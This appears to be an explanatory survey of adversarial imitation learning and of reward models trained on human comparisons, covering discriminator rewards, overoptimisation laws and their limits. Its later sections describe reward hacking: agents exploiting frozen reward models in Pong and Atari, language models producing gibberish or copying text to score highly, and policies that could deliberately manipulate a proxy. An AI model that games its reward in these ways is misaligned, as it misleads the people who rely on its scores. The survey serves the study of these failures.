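A wide gap between two rewards can also be uninformative. The optimal discriminator's logit is $\log(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$, which measures how much more often the expert visits a state-action pair than the policy does. But if the expert never goes near either of two movements, the difference between discriminator outputs of 0.001 and 0.002 depends on how the network happens to extrapolate, and the logarithm magnifies that error as much as it would a true difference.

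### Rewards that prolong or cut short an episode

The formulas also differ in sign, which matters when the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. Most implementations give no reward after an episode ends, which is equivalent to a reward of zero at every later step. $-\log(1-D)$ is always positive, so each extra step increases the agent's total reward, whereas $\log D$ is always negative, so the agent can get a higher total by ending the episode early. If $D=0.5$ at every step, a simulated walker that falls after 10 steps gets a total reward of −6.9 under $\log D$, and one that stays up for 1,000 steps gets −693.

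*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the opposite failure with three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of each one's moves, so the best discriminator gives it $D=0.5$. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the agent's, so its $D$ is 2/3. The expert never moves backward, so that move gets $D=0$. GAIL's rewards for these three moves are 0.69, 1.10 and 0 respectively. With future rewards discounted by 0.99 a step, the agent earns 2.44 by taking the detour and would earn only 1.78 by following the expert's path.

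The sum can be positive or negative, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the agent's samples, so nearly all rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents then commonly learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

In one test without demonstrations, they fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every input, which made GAIL's reward a constant 0.69 a step. They then trained a simulated one-legged hopper, whose episode ends when it falls. The hopper reached a true reward of about 1,000, around a third of the expert's and more than behavioural cloning achieved. Good results on such tasks can therefore come from the sign of the reward alone.

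*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* addresses this by letting the discriminator score the end of the episode. The algorithm adds an absorbing state, which leads only to itself, after the end of each agent episode and each demonstration. An extra input is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 in all others, and the remaining inputs are 0 in the absorbing state. If $r_{\text{abs}}$ is the reward for a step in the absorbing state and $\gamma$ is the discount, the return at the last real step is that step's reward plus $\gamma r_{\text{abs}}+\gamma^2 r_{\text{abs}}+\cdots$. Absorbing states score well if the expert finishes its task and stops, because they are then common in the demonstrations. If only the agent falls over, the discriminator associates them with the agent and scores them poorly. The added terms sum to $\gamma r_{\text{abs}}/(1-\gamma)$, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that using this formula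 directly was much less stable in practice than learning the value of the absorbing state.

They tested the change on a simulated robot arm with 600 human demonstrations, in a task where speed mattered. GAIL's reward failed completely without absorbing states, while the full method quickly learned to imitate the demonstrators. The method also reuses experience from a replay buffer, which cut interactions with the environment by a factor of about 10 on average.

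### Successes labelled as failures, and a reward that moves

The discriminator is trained with every sample from the agent labelled as a negative example, so the labels are wrong whenever the agent does well. Suppose the expert always succeeds and the agent succeeds half the time. If successful episodes look alike whoever produced them, the best $D$ is 2/3 for a success and 0 for a failure, so the reward still favours success. But suppose every demonstration also contains a shadow from the camera stand that the agent's episodes lack. A discriminator that detects the shadow can achieve a perfect loss by giving 1 to every demonstration and 0 to everything the agent does, so the agent's successes and failures receive the same reward.

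A positive-unlabelled loss corrects the labels on the assumption that some share $\eta$ of the agent's samples are as good as the expert's. The discriminator minimises

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log D]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[-\log(1-D)]-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[-\log(1-D)].$$

The last two terms estimate the loss on the agent's bad samples alone by subtracting the contribution of its good samples. With $\eta=0.5$ and no shadow, the best $D$ rises to 1 for a success and stays at 0 for a failure. But the subtraction assumes that the agent's successes look like the expert's, so it can't by itself fix a discriminator that detects the shadow.

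The other fault is that the reward changes during training. Suppose the expert chooses actions A and B equally often, and the agent chooses A 60% of the time. The logit reward is $\log(0.5/0.6)=-0.18$ for A and $0.22$ for B. If the agent overcorrects and chooses A 40% of the time, retraining the discriminator swaps the two rewards. A value network trained on the earlier rewards then predicts the wrong returns, and the rewards stored with past experience are outdated. Kostrikov and colleagues recompute the stored rewards with the latest discriminator whenever they sample from the replay buffer.

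### Limiting what the discriminator can use

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, restrict the information that reaches the classifier. An encoder turns each state $x$ into a Gaussian distribution over a 128-number code $z$, with a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance for each coordinate. The classifier must decide from a random draw of this code. The training loss has the constraint

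$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(E(z\,|\,x)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\big]\le I_c,$$

where the average covers equal numbers of expert and agent states. The left side is an upper bound on the mutual information between $x$ and $z$, meaning how much the code reveals about the state. Codes that reveal little overlap heavily, so the boundary between expert and agent becomes gradual.

Separating two equally common classes without error takes one bit of information, or 0.69 nats. Peng and colleagues set the limit $I_c$ to 0.5 nats for all their motion tasks. By a standard inequality of information theory, a classifier under this limit must misclassify at least about 5% of the codes it samples. The reward, $-\log(1-D(\mu(x)))$, is less noisy because it uses the mean of the code instead of a sample.

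A multiplier $\beta$ enforces the limit. The discriminator's loss includes $\beta$ times the excess of the KL term over $I_c$, and after each step the algorithm sets

$$\beta\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\beta+\alpha\,(\mathrm{KL}-I_c)\big),\qquad \alpha=10^{-5}.$$

$\beta$ grows when the code contains more information than the limit allows, which tightens the constraint, and falls when the code contains less. The adaptive version did better in tests than fixed values of $\beta$. A small fixed value gave the same results as GAIL, and a large one sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy.

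Peng and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to copy motion-capture recordings, using one recording per skill. The table gives the average joint-angle error in radians. The last column shows the error of a policy trained on a reward that researchers had written by hand for this task.

| Skill | GAIL | GAIL + gradient penalty | Bottleneck | Bottleneck + gradient penalty | Hand-written reward |
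|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Cartwheel | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Dance | 1.31 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Run | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Spin kick | 1.07 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

The bottleneck more than halves GAIL's error on the four acrobatic and dance skills but makes little difference to running, which GAIL could already learn. These figures come from only three runs per method. Adding noise to the discriminator's inputs or hidden layer, without a limit on information, was less effective overall. Peng and colleagues explain that a network can learn internal values so large that the noise becomes negligible, whereas the bottleneck's KL term penalises such values.

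In a harder test, agents had only video to imitate, in frames of 64 by 64 pixels. Agents trained with the bottleneck learned to run, but those trained with GAIL or a reward based on pixel differences did not. The GAIL discriminator's sensitivity was scattered over the image, while the bottleneck discriminator's was concentrated on coherent patches around the character. This would be expected if the bottleneck discourages the use of irrelevant details.

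Peng and colleagues also tested whether a learned reward still works after its discriminator stops training. They learned rewards in a maze with two internal walls, then trained new policies from scratch on a mirror image of the maze. The rewards from AIRL gave an average return of about 0, with or without a gradient penalty. Adding the bottleneck raised this to 74, and adding both the bottleneck and a gradient penalty raised it to 157, close to the expert's 153. In a simpler maze, the gradient penalty alone did as well as the combination.

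### Smooth rewards and the value function

Methods that reuse old experience, such as *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, usually train a value network and then update the policy along that network's gradient with respect to the action. The policy still gets no gradient directly from the discriminator, but a jagged reward produces a jagged value function, whose gradients may not point toward better actions.

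Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, argue that the learned reward must be locally Lipschitz, so that nearby inputs get similar scores. They enforce this with the gradient penalty from Wasserstein GANs. In their experiments, the penalty outperformed the other regularisers, and an unconstrained discriminator did worst. They say the method needs the constraint to learn anything, at least on the modest computing budget they used.

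Their theory assumes that the reward, the environment and the policy are all smooth, and bounds how fast the value function can vary. A simplified version with no randomness shows the mechanism. Let $L_r$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ be the largest factors by which the reward, the environment's next state and the policy's action can magnify a change in their inputs. A small change in the current state and action alters the immediate reward by at most $L_r$ times its size. It also alters the next state and the action taken there, by at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)$ times its size, and the discount $\gamma$ reduces the effect on the return. Adding up all future steps gives

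$$L_Q\le L_r\,(1+C+C^2+\cdots),\qquad C=\gamma L_f(1+L_\pi),$$

where $L_Q$ is the corresponding factor for the value function. If $C=0.9$, the value function is at most 10 times as steep as the reward. If $C=1.1$, the bound is already about 1,160 times $L_r$ after 50 steps. Blondé and colleagues call this growth compounding variations.

Designers control $L_r$ through the discriminator, but the environment largely determines $L_f$. When a foot hits the ground, a tiny change in position can abruptly change the outcome. A smooth reward therefore removes one source of steepness in the value function but does not guarantee that the function is smooth.

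### Adversarial motion priors

In 2021 Xue Bin Peng, the first author of the bottleneck paper, and others introduced adversarial motion priors (AMP), which adapt the discriminator to character animation. The discriminator judges pairs of successive states $(s,s')$ instead of states and actions, because motion capture records how a body moved but not which motor commands would reproduce the movement. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) had already extended GAIL's theory to such transitions. AMP's discriminator has an unbounded output and minimises a least-squares loss,

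$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[(D-1)^2]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[(D+1)^2]+\frac{w}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\|\nabla D\|^2,$$

and the reward for a transition is

$$r=\max\big(0,\;1-\tfrac14(D-1)^2\big).$$

The discriminator's reward lies between 0 and 1, so designers can add it to a task reward, such as one for reaching a target. The task reward specifies what the character should do, and the discriminator's reward keeps the movement close to the style of the recordings. Because the discriminator's reward is never negative, it also favours staying upright, which suits most locomotion tasks.

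The least-squares loss alone doesn't stop poor samples from all getting nearly the same reward. Let $d$ be the expert's share $\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$ for a transition. Without the gradient penalty, the best discriminator outputs $2d-1$, which makes the reward $1-(1-d)^2$. For $d=0.001$ and $d=0.002$, the rewards are 0.002 and 0.004, a gap only twice as wide as GAIL's. The gradient penalty has to prevent this by limiting the discriminator's slope at the expert's transitions. The output then can't drop from 1 to −1 right beside them, so movements that are nearly right still score above ones that are far off.

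### Half a million agents

Most of these methods had appeared with their own code, tasks and settings, which made them hard to compare. For *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) built one program that covered more than 50 design choices and used it to train over 500,000 agents. Their ten tasks included simulated walkers and a robot hand that had to open a door, use a hammer or turn a pen. Each task had 11 demonstrations, from which they kept only every twentieth state–action pair. The demonstrations came from humans in two tasks and from trained agents in the others.

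They first trained more than 120,000 agents with all settings chosen at random, then dropped the clearly poor values and trained another 250,000. They scored each option by the 95th percentile of performance, averaged over training, among all the runs that used it. This is roughly the result to expect from the best of 13 random attempts at tuning the other settings.

The results support the account of reward signs. Without absorbing states, GAIL's positive reward did much better than the others in tasks where a longer episode usually meant better behaviour. Adding absorbing states removed this advantage. With absorbing states and demonstrations from trained agents, the sum $\log D-\log(1-D)$ did best, with $\log D$ only marginally behind. GAIL's reward fell short on the humanoid and pen tasks. But the choice of reward often mattered less than whether and how the program rescaled the observations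 before feeding them to the networks.

The study's results on regularisers qualify the claim that a Lipschitz constraint is necessary. Spectral normalisation performed best overall. Gradient penalties came close, as did dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and weight decay, which shrinks its weights. On the four easiest tasks, agents did very well without any explicit regulariser. In a later version of their paper, Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother, though less directly.

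Some agents succeeded with no regulariser. For these, Orsini and colleagues found that the best learning rate for the discriminator was $10^{-6}$, 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. They suspect that such slow training acts as a regulariser. This fits the evidence from image GANs that lightly trained discriminators remain useful.

Human demonstrations changed several of the rankings. GAIL's reward did best, regularisation mattered more, and smaller discriminators with lower learning rates worked better. The discriminator also did better when given states without actions. Orsini and colleagues infer that a discriminator overfits more easily to quirks in human behaviour than to those of trained agents. On the two human tasks, the positive-unlabelled loss beat spectral normalisation.

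They suggest an explanation for the change in the best reward. With an optimal discriminator, the sum trains the policy to minimise $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|\rho_E)$, which can be infinite if the agent does something that the expert never does. GAIL's form corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which has a finite maximum. A bounded penalty may be safer on these tasks because the agent could not match the demonstrations exactly. People had stopped when they judged the task complete, whereas the agent's episodes always lasted 200 steps. This remains a hypothesis, because there were only two such tasks and some of the hammer demonstrations were probably failures.

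### A fixed reward in place of the discriminator

Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, measured how an AMP discriminator behaves while a simulated humanoid learns to walk. They stopped updating the policy after 2, 5 or 10 million samples and kept training the discriminator. The rewards for the policy's movements still varied widely, though less for policies that had trained longer and so moved more like the recordings.

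They also repeated Arjovsky and Bottou's frozen-generator experiment, using policies stopped after 0.5, 2 and 5 million samples. A retrained discriminator reached an accuracy of 1.0 within 75 iterations. Its slope fell towards zero, as did its output for everything the policy did. A policy rewarded with $D$ itself would learn nothing at that point. However, these tests used a log loss instead of AMP's original least squares, and they trained the discriminator against a fixed policy, whereas in normal training the policy keeps changing.

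NEAR trains its reward network before policy training starts, then keeps it fixed. It adds Gaussian noise to the recorded transitions and trains the network to assign each point an energy, which is higher closer to the recordings. The training loss, denoising score matching, makes the energy's slope point from each noisy sample back towards the original. For a single recorded point at 0 on a line and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the ideal energy is $-x^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant. Agent samples at distances 5 and 6 then get different rewards, whereas a perfect discriminator could score both at 0.

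The network is reliable only where noisy samples fell during training, so covering movements far from the recordings requires heavy noise. But heavy noise also blurs the recordings and makes the target less exact. NEAR therefore uses 50 noise levels, from 20 down to 0.01. The policy starts with the heaviest, moves to the next lighter level when its average return has risen by a set percentage, and moves back to the previous level if the return falls by the same percentage.

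Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with AMP on six motions, with five training runs each and only the learned rewards. Pose error is the average distance between the agent's body and the recorded one, so lower is better. Spectral arc length measures smoothness, and values closer to the expert's are better.

| Motion (number of recordings) | Pose error, NEAR | Pose error, AMP | Arc length, NEAR | Arc length, AMP | Arc length, expert |
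|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking (74) | 0.51 | 0.51 | −7.52 | −8.78 | −5.4 |
| Running (26) | 0.62 | 0.65 | −7.24 | −9.71 | −3.79 |
| Left punch (19) | 0.37 | 0.32 | −6.87 | −9.93 | −1.73 |
| Crane pose (3) | 0.94 | 0.82 | −6.6 | −8.1 | −12.28 |
| Mummy walk (1) | 0.66 | 0.41 | −4.72 | −13.84 | −4.71 |
| Spin kick (1) | 0.78 | 0.58 | −5.59 | −3.16 | −3.39 |

NEAR came closer than AMP to the expert's smoothness on four motions. It also matched the expert's walking and running speeds better. AMP's humanoid walked at 1.87 metres per second, NEAR's at 1.25 and the expert at 1.31. NEAR's pose error was equal to AMP's on walking, slightly lower on running and higher on the other four motions. It trailed AMP most on the two motions with a single recording. A discriminator only has to tell two sets of movements apart, whereas an energy function has to represent the expert's whole distribution,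 and one recording provides little data for that.

With an added task reward, NEAR earned higher returns than AMP at walking to a target (2.75 against 2.23) and running to one (1.74 against −0.15). AMP did slightly better when the humanoid also had to punch the target (3.85 against 3.6).

NEAR's pose error varied more between runs than AMP's on five of the six motions, although a fixed reward might be expected to make training more repeatable. On the mummy walk, the standard deviation was 0.39 for NEAR and 0.01 for AMP. This may be partly because NEAR's reward still changes when the noise level switches. Diwan and colleagues saw returns drop after switches at the lighter levels. Keeping one heavy noise level throughout worked about as well as switching for walking and running, but it raised the error on the crane pose from 0.94 to 1.38.

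Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully explain why adversarial training performs about as well as a method designed to avoid its faults. They suggest that the policy's constantly changing movements may prevent the discriminator from becoming perfect. If so, the changes that make the discriminator's reward unsteady also keep it from going flat.

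## Reward models from human comparisons, and policies that outran them, 2017 to 2022

A discriminator's training labels are free, but training a reward model requires paying people to compare outputs. The cheapest plan is to collect the comparisons once, freeze the reward model, and train the policy against it as long as the score keeps rising. Between 2017 and 2022, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind measured how that plan affected the true reward.

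### Frozen reward models in games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained agents on simulated robots and Atari games without showing them the true reward. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent and picked the better clip. A reward model assigned a reward to every moment and was trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, using the sum of a clip's rewards as its score. The fit assumed a 10% chance of a random answer, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious. While the policy trained on the predicted reward, people compared clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far.

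Agents trained with a reward model learned from 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well on eight robotics tasks as agents trained on the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the method one at a time. When all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, the agent performed poorly. On Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it played extremely long volleys, repeating the same sequence of moves. The comparisons in this test came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so human error can't explain the failure. Christiano and colleagues attribute it to the agent's behaviour changing during training, so that a reward model fitted only to early behaviour captures only part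 of the true reward.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested on nine games whether a reward model is safer to freeze once it has been trained on good play. They first trained agents with expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 comparisons, mostly generated by a program from the game's score. For each game, they then froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent from scratch against it.

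The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had trained alongside a changing reward model, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In these three games, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the true score collapsed, because the agents had found behaviours that the reward model overrated.

When annotators keep comparing clips during training, a behaviour that exploits the reward model soon appears in the clips they see. They rank it lower, and the next version of the reward model gives it a lower score. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in the true score with continuing feedback, especially when the labels were noisy, but they found persistent reward hacking only when they trained without new feedback.

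### From games to text

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters in the version they used. Labellers chose the best of four texts, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The policy trained on its scores with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Ziegler and colleagues also added a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from its starting point. If $\rho$ is the original model, $\pi$ the policy and $r$ the reward model's score, the reward for output $y$ to prompt $x$ is

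$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\,|\,x)}{\rho(y\,|\,x)}.$$

Averaged over the policy's outputs, the second term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model.

To see what the penalty prevents, they replaced the labellers with a classifier of product reviews and trained the policy directly on its score, the log odds that a text is positive. Without the penalty, the average score reached about 8, which corresponds to a 99.97% probability of being positive, but the texts were gibberish, with strings such as "easily easily easily". The classifier had trained on real reviews, so it had not learned to score such strings sensibly.

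With the penalty and 5,000 human comparisons, labellers preferred the trained policy's story continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was a positive mood, and 86% when it was vivid description. Collecting fresh comparisons during training made no difference on these tasks. On summaries, with 60,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh comparisons roughly two-thirds of the time, though human evaluations of summaries were noisy.

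The summaries also revealed a fault in the labels. Labellers had rewarded copying, which the researchers didn't want, and the policies had learned to do it. They copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles, yet labellers preferred their summaries to human-written ones in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news. The instructions penalised inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and labellers could check copied sentences very quickly. Ziegler and colleagues didn't catch the problem in time because continuous data collection had made quality control harder.

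Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, switched to collecting comparisons in large batches and trained their labellers closely. On a subset of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. People preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate reference summaries.

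They then measured how far a policy can move from the original model before the reward model stops being useful. They trained several policies against an earlier version of the reward model, each with a different KL penalty, and labellers compared the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. Weaker penalties let the policy move much further. With this reward model, a coefficient $\beta$ of 0.10 led to a KL divergence of 3.8 nats, and a coefficient of 0.05 led to 19 nats. One policy reached 250 nats, which is about 5.2 nats per token for a 48-token summary, so a typical token was roughly 180 times as likely under the trained policy as under the original model.

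Human preference rose at first as the KL divergence grew, then fell. Eventually the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with people's choices. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE, a hand-written measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference, quality peaked sooner than with the reward models and at a substantially lower level.

### A reward model in place of the labellers

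Each point on that curve requires new human judgements, so measuring many curves would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the labellers with a gold model, a large reward model whose score they defined as the true reward. The gold model could score outputs without new human judgements, so they could measure the true reward throughout training and repeat the experiment with many proxy reward models.

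Gao and colleagues' gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 models to follow instructions. It was used to label 100,000 pairs of replies, and the reply with the higher gold score always won. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and used the other 10,000 as a test set. The policy had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments. The researchers shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average was 0, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

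They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ replies from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This changes no parameters, but it does change the distribution of replies, and its KL divergence from the starting policy has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

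This gives about 0.6 nats for $n=4$, 5.9 for $n=1{,}000$ and 10 for $n=60{,}000$.

Among 10 replies to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy reward model scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 replies, the highest proxy score was 0.90, for a reply about a tornado with a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the highest was 0.95, for a reply describing a pothole with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are this erratic, so the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

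### The two laws

KL divergence behaves roughly like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues used its square root, $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, as the measure of how far the policy had moved. The average gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. Broadly, $a$ determines the early gain and $b$ the later loss.

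Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted the data, and did not derive them from a theory. They settled on the best-of-$n$ law using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The law for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. They tried a version with $\log(1+d)$, which has a finite slope there, but it extrapolated substantially worse.

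Setting the derivative of the second law to zero gives $\log d = a/b-1$, so the true reward peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, where it equals $b\,d$. With the invented values $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the peak is about 1.36, at $d=e\approx2.72$, or a KL divergence of about 7.4. The true reward falls back to zero at $d=e^2\approx7.39$, a KL divergence of about 55. The table also shows a proxy with the same $a$ and a smaller $b$.

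| $d$ | KL divergence | True reward, $b=0.5$ | True reward, $b=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 | 1.63 |
| 4.48 | 20 | 1.12 | 1.79 |
| 7.39 | 55 | 0 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 | 0.79 |

Cutting $b$ by a fifth moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. The two proxies look equally good at the start and differ only once the policy has moved some distance.

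Under this law, the gain always falls to zero at $e$ times the distance of the peak, or about 7.4 times its KL divergence. Under the best-of-$n$ law, it falls to zero at twice the distance, or four times the KL divergence. In practice, trainers can't find the peak from the proxy reward, which keeps rising past it.

### Larger reward models, more data and the KL penalty

In the experiments on reward-model size, the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fit every size, while $b$ fell as the reward model grew. The right-hand columns of the table therefore roughly represent a smaller and a larger reward model.

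More comparisons also led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, though the coefficients followed a less regular pattern. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a Bradley–Terry loss of 0.686 on held-out data, compared with 0.693 for a coin flip. Four passes through the same data reduced the loss only to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

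Gao and colleagues found little sign that a larger policy exploits a reward model faster. They compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger one started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. They tested only two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much larger policies.

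Reinforcement learning reached a given gold score, and later began to lose it, at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling. A policy can increase its KL divergence by changing its wording in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score. A KL divergence that is safe for one method therefore can't be assumed safe for another. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

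At a given KL divergence, runs with the widely used KL penalty had a higher proxy score than runs without it, but about the same gold score. The penalty made the policy settle at some distance from its start, so its effect on the true reward was like that of early stopping at the same distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to training settings, and later theory addresses in more detail when a KL penalty can protect the true reward.

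The law can also be used to estimate roughly the value of fresh comparisons. Suppose the distance $d$ is divided into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model trained before each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the final true reward is higher by $b\,d\log k$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, a policy optimized against one reward model to $d=7.39$ gains no true reward, while one that gets a new reward model halfway gains 2.56. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions, and the formula must fail for large $k$, because it predicts unlimited gains from more frequent retraining. The predicted direction agrees with the results from Pong and the other Atari games.

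### Noise, drift and shortcuts

Gao and colleagues use a classification of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The classification separates several reasons a proxy fails under optimisation.

The simplest is selection for noise. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among outputs with proxy score $c$, the average true reward is

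$$\mathbb{E}[X\,|\,X+Z=c]=c\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the error's variance is a quarter of the true reward's, the factor is 0.8, so outputs with a proxy score of 5 have an average true reward of 4. The average true reward is lower than the score because selecting high scorers also selects for positive errors, but it still rises with the proxy score. Noise of this kind can't produce the fall in the gold score, so either the errors have a different distribution or something else is wrong too.

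Drift can make the true score fall. The reward model was trained on comparisons of an earlier policy's replies, and the current policy's replies resemble those less as training proceeds. Suppose the longer answer was always better in the comparisons, but no answer exceeded 200 words. A reward model could learn that longer is always better, and the error would not show until the policy started writing 1,000-word answers. The gibberish that scored 99.97% positive is an extreme case. Gao and colleagues expect drift to be the main cause of the $b$ term, which would explain why $b$ shrinks as reward models get larger and more robust. They attribute the gap between the slope of the proxy score and $a$ to noise. This division is an interpretation of the fitted curves, since no experiment varied noise and drift separately.

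A reward model that has learned a shortcut can mislead the policy even on outputs similar to its training data. If informative answers tend to be long, for example, the reward model can predict people's choices fairly well from length alone. The policy can then raise its score by making answers longer without making them more informative.

Stiennon and colleagues measured their reward model's bias towards longer summaries. They asked labellers to improve summaries with minimal edits, then checked how often the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred the edited version. It did so 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the edit made the summary shorter, however, the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Their trained policies also wrote longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered people's preference for these summaries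 by about 5 percentage points, to around 65% for the largest policy. Some of the extra length was useful, since a longer summary can cover more of the post.

Correcting for one known shortcut, such as length, may not be enough to prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between KL divergence and quality, but did not reduce overoptimisation and might have made it worse.

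The classification also includes cases where the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not think their models could do this, and they warn that the laws may break down for models that can.

### What a gold model leaves out

The gold-model design isolates one kind of error, the difference between a reward model and whatever produced its labels. Because the gold labels contain no random mistakes, overoptimisation in these experiments must come from the proxy's limited size, its limited data or the way it generalises. Perfectly consistent labellers would therefore not prevent it.

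But the design assumes that the labels reflect what people want. A gold model trained on the judgements of Ziegler and colleagues' labellers would have favoured copied sentences, and a policy that copied everything would have scored very well. Gao and colleagues name this second source of error as the main limitation of their work. It mattered in the Atari experiments, where Ibarz and colleagues found that human labels led to clearly worse play than labels computed from the game's score in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. Annotators had tried to reward promising exploration, but their preferences left agents stuck in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

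The gold model is also a learned critic and makes mistakes, as when it scored the pothole reply to the riddle above higher than "A sponge". Its scores are extrapolations too once the policy has moved far from its starting point, so a falling gold score doesn't prove that people would like the replies less. The gold and proxy models were also both GPT-3 models. If they both missed errors that human readers would notice, the actual quality of the replies could start to fall earlier than the curves show.

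The rise and fall doesn't depend on the gold model, because Stiennon and colleagues had already found it with human labellers. The exact formulas have less support. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* fitted the law $d(a-b\log d)$ to the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the policy's outputs to reference texts. The typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. This extends the law to other training methods and another kind of labeller, though GPT-4 is still a substitute for human judges.

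*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes a theoretical approach to how much reward a policy can gain under two separate limits, one on the amount of preference data and one on the distance the policy may travel. It cites the 2022 gold-model experiment as its closest empirical precedent and describes accurate scaling laws as an eventual goal. Neither the 2024 fits nor this theory establishes whether the 2022 curves hold for the much larger reward models and policies of 2025 and 2026. Researchers would have to measure $a$ and $b$, which determine the position of the peak, again for each new system.

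## Penalties on drift and committees of critics, 2018 to 2024

A policy trained on a value network's scores moves towards whatever the network overrates, just as it does with a frozen reward model. In robot control, the network's scores also feed into its own training, so the errors can grow. Researchers in that field found several fixes, including taking the lower of two critics' scores, which was later used in reward modelling.

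### Overestimated values in robot control

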